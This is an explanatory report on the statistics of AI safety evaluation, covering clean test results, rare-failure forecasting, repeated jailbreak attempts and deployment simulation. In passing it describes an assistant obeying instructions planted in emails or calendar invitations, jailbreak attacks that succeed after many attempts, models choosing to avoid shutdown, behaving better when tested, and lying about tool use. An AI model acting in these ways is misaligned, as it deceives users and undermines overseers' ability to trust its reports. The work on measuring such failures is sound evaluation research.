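When a harm is rarer, passing every prompt in a test of a given size is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Kaur usually sets the acceptable failure rate at half the dangerous one. Suppose a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, and the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate 1 in 2,000. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one, so someone who started at even odds should still give the dangerous rate a 44% probability. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to about 7%.

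The table gives the number of clean tests needed to shift the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor of 2, 10 or 100. The last column gives the number needed to keep a dangerous system's chance of passing below 5%.

| Dangerous rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Under 5% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
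| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The factor a regulator should ask for depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay an acceptable one. If it is 100 times worse, and the odds start out even, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 independent tests, which would put every figure in the bottom row out of reach. A company can easily generate more prompts than this by computer, but it will struggle to keep them independent.

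Kaur then checked the size of eight published test suites against these requirements. Seven of the eight are large enough that a dangerous model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to do this for a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time and the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, 12% of the time.

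The suites do worse at comparing two models. Their chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%, and reaching an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit assumes the same failure rates for every suite, so its results differ only because the suites have different numbers of prompts. It does not show which suite is better, partly because they measure different things. One of the eight suites tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice exam.

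### One failure against a clean sheet

Suppose a system's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000, the dangerous rate, or 1 in 2,000. In a test of 520 prompts, a single failure multiplies the odds of the dangerous rate by 1.54, while no failures divides them by 1.30, so the single failure is stronger evidence. If the lower rate stays at half the dangerous rate, the two results are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts that is 1.33 in 1,000, and above it a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure.

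Kaur's main example of this reversal is a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, at which a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results support the acceptable rate, because in 520 prompts a dangerous model would fail about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times. With 520 prompts, a single failure supports the acceptable rate whenever the dangerous rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000. A result of no failures outweighs a single failure that counts against the model only when the dangerous rate is between 1.33 and about 2.7 in 1,000.

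All of this concerns how often a model fails. A test of ordinary prompts with no failures is very little evidence that the model is incapable of producing a particular output, such as working instructions for a weapon.

### Starting from all possible rates

The results also depend heavily on which two failure rates the analyst compares. Passing all 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 1.3 when the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, but by about 110 when they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Since the true rate may be neither of the two, a more natural approach is to spread belief over all possible rates and revise it after the test.

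Littlewood and Strigini calculated how reliable software is likely to be after it has run for some time without failing. Starting from a prior (the belief held before the test) that treats every failure rate alike, they found a 50:50 chance that the software would run for as long again without failing. Showing a median of a billion hours before the first failure would therefore require a billion hours without failure. They admitted that this prior is unrealistic, but a more confident one does not help much. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours must already have given it a 46% chance before the test.

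The same calculation works for the invented assistant. If every compliance rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the chance of no compliance with the next m planted emails after n clean tests is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 1,000 clean tests and 2,400 emails a year, this is 29%, so there is a 71% chance that the assistant will obey at least one. Other priors give quite different answers from the same test:

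| Belief before the test | Expected compliances in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 100% equally likely | 2.4 | 71% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours rates near 0 and 100% | 1.2 | 46% |
| Each factor of ten between one in a million and 1 equally likely | 0.4 | 19% |

Someone who knows nothing about the assistant could defend any of these. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when there are no failures, priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions, and it recommends building in whatever the analyst knows. For example, the company knows that the old version obeyed about 2% of planted emails, and it may also know that retraining has reduced such rates before.

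The paper also warns against using the 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. The bound of 0.3% gives 7 compliances a year, which is three to nineteen times the number expected under the priors in the table. An analyst who uses such a bound at every step of an event tree will get an estimate of leaks that is too high to be credible.

### Skilled campaigns and positive controls

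A clean result is worth more if the test was likely to find the fault. Let q₁ be the probability that a test succeeds against a dangerous system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n clean tests is then

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a skilled red-team campaign. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards the model being acceptable. Shifting them as far with fixed prompts takes about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if a dangerous model fails on 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. Part of the gap arises because the campaign's success rates differ by a factor of 9 and the prompts' failure rates by only a factor of 2. But with failure rates of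 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 9,000, it would still take about 2,500 prompts. One campaign is stronger evidence than one prompt because a skilled team would probably find a fault that exists, while a single prompt would almost certainly miss it.

Even if a campaign usually succeeds against dangerous models, its failure can be weak evidence of safety if it also usually succeeds against acceptable ones. In Kaur's other illustrative case, the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 85% of the time against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign then shifts the odds towards the model being acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. Five unsuccessful campaigns shift them by about 7.6, less than one does in the previous case. This could happen if the testers counted any email the assistant forwarded as a success, even a newsletter.

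The 90% and 10% are probabilities for a whole campaign, so each campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it takes. Three unsuccessful campaigns shift the odds between Kaur's two hypotheses by a factor of 729, but that is convincing only if the model must be close to one of the two. The exact bound for three clean trials is 63%, so a model that fails in more than half of all campaigns could still have passed.

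To find q₁, the company needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the fault. Without one, nobody can tell whether a clean result means that the model is safe or that the test was weak. The invented company can use the old version of its assistant, which obeyed planted emails before it was retrained. It should send the 1,000 new emails to that version too. If the old version also ignores them all, the clean result is no evidence that the retraining worked. For campaigns, the company should have testers attack both versions without knowing which is which.

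Positive controls give only an uncertain estimate of q₁. If testers break the old version in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to 99.7%. With q₀ still at 10%, an unsuccessful campaign against the new version shifts the odds by a factor of 9 if q₁ is 90%, but only 2 if q₁ is 56%. If testers break the old version only once in ten campaigns and q₁ is 10%, the factor cannot exceed 1.11, however low q₀ is. The control also has to resemble the model under test, because the measured q₁ would be too high if the new version recognised tests and behaved better in them.

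According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed against these models. The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. An upper bound on q₀ is enough, since a higher q₀ makes a clean result count for less.

### What to publish beside a clean result

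Kaur offers a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, and argues that laboratories already hold the data to fill it in. That is probably true of the counts but optimistic about q₀. None of the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed reported how closely related the trials were. Much of the template follows from a few facts, which a laboratory could publish in half a page:

- the harm, the assumed attacker and the safeguards that were switched on;
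- the test procedure and what counts as one trial, whether a prompt, an answer or a campaign;
- the exact number of trials and of failures in that same unit, and the number of answers per prompt;
- how many separate templates or sources the prompts came from, and how strongly results within each one agree;
- the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, with a second bound that allows for related prompts;
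- how often the same test succeeded against a positive control, and an estimate or upper bound for an acceptable model;
- the two failure rates under comparison, the likelihood ratio, and the threshold it had to meet, with the costs and prior odds behind that threshold;
- how the test prompts differ from real use, and how the model did on rewordings and on kinds of attack that its developers had not trained it against.

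Kaur wants laboratories to settle the harm categories and the decision rule before they test, and then to state the strongest claim the result supports. If the emails were independent and the judge missed no failures, the strongest claim about the invented assistant would be, with 95% confidence, that it obeys at most 0.3% of planted emails of the kind tested when the outgoing filter is off.

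## Projecting rare failures to the scale of deployment

Suppose the invented email assistant has a fault that shows up in one task in a million. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but in a year of 120 million tasks it would show up about 120 times. By the rule of three, the company would need three million tests without a failure to rule out a fault that common. Researchers estimate such low rates from smaller tests either by measuring how close a system comes to failing and extrapolating, or by making failures artificially common and correcting for that.

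### Adding up small risks

Let p_i be the probability that query number i produces the failure. The expected number of failures is the sum of these probabilities. If the answers are independent of each other, the *aggregate risk*, which is the probability of at least one failure in n queries, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n), or 1 − Π(1 − p_i) for short

A few queries can account for nearly all of the risk in a deployment. Suppose a deployment receives 100,000 queries, of which ten each have a 1% chance of causing a failure and the rest each have a one-in-a-billion chance. The chance of at least one failure is 9.6%, and the ten risky queries account for 99.9% of the expected failures. A test of 1,000 queries drawn at random from the 100,000 would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

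Many tiny risks can add up to the same total. If each of the 100,000 queries had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.5%, and no single query would stand out. An analyst therefore has to estimate the whole distribution of p_i, especially its upper end, where a small test has the fewest examples.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, introduced a method for projecting rare failures to the scale of deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Later researchers have extended and tested it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. The method uses the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a single answer to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. Two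 queries that were both refused in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, say one in a billion and one in a hundred, and a test that records only whether the unwanted behaviour occurred misses this difference.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Turn each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p.
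3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score at that point, turned back into a probability, is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard distributions. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the points in step 3 lie close to a straight line at the upper end. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers use more computing power. They reasoned that trying more queries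 is also a kind of search. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but whether the line is straight has to be tested with data.

As a worked case, suppose that 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 1,000. Two points are enough to fix the line:

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
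|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 (projected) | 0.56% | 5.18 | −1.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 (projected) | 2.1% | 3.89 | −1.36 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.29, which is the same as multiplying −log p by 0.75. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time. With a single logarithm instead of a double one, the forecast probability would keep growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, reaching 10% at 100,000 queries and 100% at a million, and would exceed 100% beyond that.

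The line can also show how often queries exceed a given elicitation probability. Here it implies that about one query in 6.6 million has a probability above 10%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing queries at random. They use measured probabilities for ordinary queries and probabilities extrapolated from the line for queries rarer than any in the test.

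### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They put these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each (the model before it is trained to be an assistant). They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key term within it, because they could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating thousands of answers. In a second experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts (standing instructions from the business that deploys a model). One option in each question was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

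They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Line through top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
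| Share of queries above a set probability of the key term | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one fixed sentence in up to 500,000 answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The first row is the main test, and its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all settings, 72% did, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to bring the average error to 1.7. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve, so they usually overestimated the risk.

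A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm because a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key term. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of this improvement comes from an easier task. With at most 500 answers per query, the lowest nonzero rate they could record was 0.2%, which leaves little room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

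None of these forecasts extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test queries always came from the same source as the queries being forecast. The invented company would have to extrapolate about five orders of magnitude, from 1,000 test emails to 120 million tasks.

The method did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to forecast replies that begin with an offensive word, on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one sample, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the worst of 2,050 other prompts, even though that set was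 only about eight times as large.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high, which fits the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues reported. Omitting a rare kind of query from the test has the opposite effect. Jones and colleagues produced all their queries on a topic from a single instruction, while real toxic prompts come in many kinds. This difference may explain why the two studies found errors in opposite directions.

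### Repeated attempts at the same goal

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for predicting how far success will rise after many attempts. Each harmful request has its own probability θ of success per attempt, and SABER assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A request survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

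share of requests broken at least once ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The formula has a simple explanation. After N attempts, the requests that survive are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of requests below a small value x is proportional to x^α. A small α means that many requests are nearly immune, so success grows slowly. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means fast growth, but their formula implies the reverse.)

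In the first red-team test of the invented assistant, 3% of attempts succeeded, and the assumed correlation within templates was 0.1. A Beta distribution with these properties has α = 0.27 and β = 8.73. It implies that 28% of templates should work at least once in 20 attempts, which matches the 14 of 50 that did. This figure uses the exact average, because 20 attempts are too few for the formula above. For 1,000 attempts per template, the formula gives 1 − 1.77 × 1,000^(−0.27), so about 73% of templates should work at least once. Using each template's observed success rate as its true rate could never give more than 28%, because the 36 templates that failed all 20 times would have a rate of zero.

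In practice, SABER estimates α and β from the number of successes on each request. Its most accurate version then starts from the success rate observed after n attempts and shrinks only the share that is left:

success after N ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges, for 12 combinations. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive calculation. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by six points. This is a good result, but the predictions covered only ten times as many attempts as the data, and in every combination the attack had succeeded on at least 72% of requests by the end.

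The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, randomly changing letters and capitals in the request was at first less successful than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack text. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. A company that ranks attacks by a single attempt may therefore defend against the wrong one. The formula covers only attackers who repeat a fixed procedure, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner.

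### Making rare answers common

Forecasts like these require each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to estimate it well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test with one answer per query can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

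To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, an old technique for estimating rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity that leads it to refuse. They collect answers from the copy, have a judge pick out the harmful ones, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They then estimate the original model's rate of harm by adding up the weights and dividing by the number of all the answers collected.

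Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe copy once in ten. In 500 answers, the copy will produce about 50 harmful ones. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, and a few very large ones make the estimate unstable. The problem is worse when the copy differs too much from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or have the copy write only the first few words of an answer and the original finish it. They choose the best settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

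Angell and colleagues checked the method on five open models by comparing its estimates with rates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The estimates mostly agreed with those rates and required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But 10,000 answers cannot confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, and they left out requests for which the ordinary sample contained no harm. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the check does not show whether those are right.

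They also found that the estimates depend heavily on wording. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing. A rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from people who ask the same thing in their own words.

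Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The result shows that the method can forecast the worst case among new wordings of known requests, but not how well it would do on new requests.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the forerunner of this work, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next word, for words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton used models small enough to find the true rates by running about four billion inputs, which makes this one of the few checks at such low rates. Each method could then use about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which searched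 for inputs that produce the word, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find real examples of the failure. If the inputs that cause the failure are too hard to find, the estimate will be zero. Their experiments used random strings of words as input and a single word as output, which is very different from an email assistant reading a message and deciding what to do. Schwarzer and Niekum also object to importance sampling because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

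Several groups have since worked on the same problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises the error measures that Wu and Hilton used, which break down when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's correction for this requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a new model. The paper also proposes estimating rare events in levels. If 1% of inputs reach a first warning level, 1% of those reach a second, and 1% of those end in failure, the failure rate is one in a million, though no single step is rarer than 1%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts other rare-event techniques to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, with no need for an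 unsafe copy, and keeps moving effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end in the failure.

### How a wrong assumption shows in the data

Forecasts for future queries assume that these come from the same source as the test queries. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the success of a mixture of attacks from the mildest kind alone, and the squared error rose from about 3 to 14. A company can look for such a shift once its system is in use. If 1% of test queries scored above some level, about 1% of real queries should too. If 3% do, the real queries are riskier than the test, and the forecast is probably too low. (The next section deals with differences between tests and real use.)

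The shape of the upper end is easier to check because the company can do so before release. It can fit the line to 1,000 queries, score another 10,000, and see where the highest new scores fall. The forecast is too low if these scores rise increasingly above the line, and too high if they fall below it. A single stray point is weak evidence, since the highest score varies a lot by chance. For SABER, the equivalent plot shows the logarithm of the share of unbroken requests against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The plot should be a straight line sloping down. If it flattens out, some requests are practically immune, and SABER will overestimate how often attacks succeed.

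A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts, as in the red-team test, and can make a forecast too high. If this happened, the judge would start to flag answers to requests that had never seemed to produce harmful ones, at a similar slow rate, and a person who read the flagged answers would find refusals. To show that the judge's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless answers without a false alarm.

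Importance sampling is even more sensitive to false alarms. In the example with 500 answers, each harmful answer had a weight of 0.001, while a refusal had a weight of about 1.1 because the original model refuses more often than the unsafe copy. If the judge mistakes a single refusal for harm, the estimate rises by about 0.0022, which is 22 times the true rate. When one or two answers account for most of the estimate, a false alarm may be the cause, so testers should read the answers with the largest weights themselves.

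Testing may give no warning of a new kind of failure. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, which the invented assistant almost always obeys. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of including one, while a year of use includes about 1,200. Even if the scores for ordinary tasks follow a straight line, the forecast will be far too low. Once the system is in use, a group of similar queries will appear well above the line, whereas a tail with the wrong shape would make the scores bend away from it gradually. Importance sampling can also miss a new kind of failure if the unsafe copy hardly ever produces it. Testers could compare estimates from two copies made unsafe in different ways, since a large disagreement would suggest that at least one copy is missing some failures.

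Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can predict a rare kind of query from common ones that carry no information about it. They propose retraining the model instead, so that its riskiest queries fall close to the line that the test would give. In a game where users try to extract a password from a small model, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of about 3. The training needs safeguards because a model can also become predictable by getting worse. In a trial without them, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. The new test queries were all of kinds that had appeared in training, so the experiments do not show that retraining would help with calendar invitations if the training had left them out.

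## From test results to failure rates in ordinary use

The accuracy of a forecast from test queries depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Red-team prompts differ greatly from ordinary traffic because testers choose them for being difficult. Their results can still help estimate the *deployment rate*, which is how often a failure occurs per unit of exposure once the system is in real use. But the developer also has to know how common each kind of prompt is in real use, which red-team tests cannot measure.

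### Weighting by share of traffic

Suppose a developer divides all traffic into kinds of use that do not overlap. If kind i makes up a share s_i of the traffic and fails at a rate r_i, then

deployment rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s_k r_k

Take a chatbot that fails on 10% of hard prompts, which are 1 in 10,000 of its traffic, and on 5 in a million of all other prompts. Its deployment rate is

0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.000015, or 1.5 in 100,000.

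Hard prompts cause two thirds of these failures. If hard prompts became ten times as common, the deployment rate would rise to 10.5 in 100,000, seven times as high, even though the chatbot and its test results had not changed.

If the developer doesn't know the shares, the deployment rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest of the separate rates, which here are 5 in a million and 10%, a 20,000-fold difference. Running more hard prompts would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

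Usage logs can supply the shares, but small shares are difficult to measure. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is hard. If the program that sorts the logs catches every hard prompt but also mislabels one ordinary prompt in 1,000, it will report a share of about 11 in 10,000. The hard prompts in the test also have to be typical of those users send, but a red team's prompts are usually nastier.

We can learn little about failure rates in ordinary use from a test rate alone, as real figures show. OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", which come from real traffic and made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of these tests with what happened after release. The table gives some of the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026.

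| Kind of failure | Rate on challenging prompts | Rate in real traffic, per 100,000 answers | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

Applying the ratio for sexual content to graphic violence would give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 20. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a later model, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

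### Replaying past conversations

*Deployment simulation* avoids the need to know the shares. A developer replays real past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. In a random sample of conversations, each kind of use turns up about as often as it does in real traffic. OpenAI published its version of the method in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
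2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Add these to the list, fix a grading procedure for every kind, and count. The share of answers with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were disallowed content such as hate and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers.

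The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They therefore made the forecasts in their main analysis without knowing the outcomes, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

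### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's most prominent result is how well each method predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three launches, 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). With the dishonesty categories included, the simulation was right for 84% of changes this large.

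The simulation did better than the challenging prompts, but the comparison covers only thirteen cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction of change. If small changes also count, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. On GPT-5.4, the only launch with blind forecasts, each was right in 7 of 9 cases.

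OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the launches. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always hundreds of times as common as others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also achieve a high correlation.

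A stricter test is whether the simulation does better than assuming that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues registered as their primary hypothesis that it would, and the results for GPT-5.4 did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The table shows a few of these categories.

| Failures per 100,000 answers | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
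|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast rate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The old model's rate was a closer estimate, too low by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

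The average depends heavily on a few common failures. For a forecast p and K failures in N answers, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The score is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable. Missing by a given proportion raises the score far more for a common failure than for a rare one. The comparison is best read as a tie, because the result depends heavily on individual types of failure. The simulation would have been ahead on average if fabricated facts were left out, and much further behind if lying about tools were left out. It was also ahead in the registered analysis, though not by a statistically significant margin, until the researchers found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

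OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's estimate was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than the predecessor's rate was in 8 of them, compared with 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but choosing categories this way guarantees that the predecessor's rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one, and nobody knows before release which categories will qualify.

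The researchers also tried converting the challenging-prompt results into real rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the test rates and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's real rate. This method uses data from past models in place of the unknown shares, but three points are few for fitting a line. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than the fitted forecasts in 6 of 9 categories. The average difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the fitted forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

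Less evidence supports the search for unlisted failures. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared, but this test was also retrospective and covered only one fairly common failure. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of failure. If the search always detects a failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 answers, but that assumption has not been tested.

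### Simulated environment and changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any gap between that replay and the real rate must come from the simulation or from chance, since the model and the traffic are the same. The total error is a product of two factors:

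actual ÷ forecast = (actual ÷ replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic ÷ forecast)

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of new traffic gives 20, and the actual rate is 30. The traffic then accounts for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched the actual rate.

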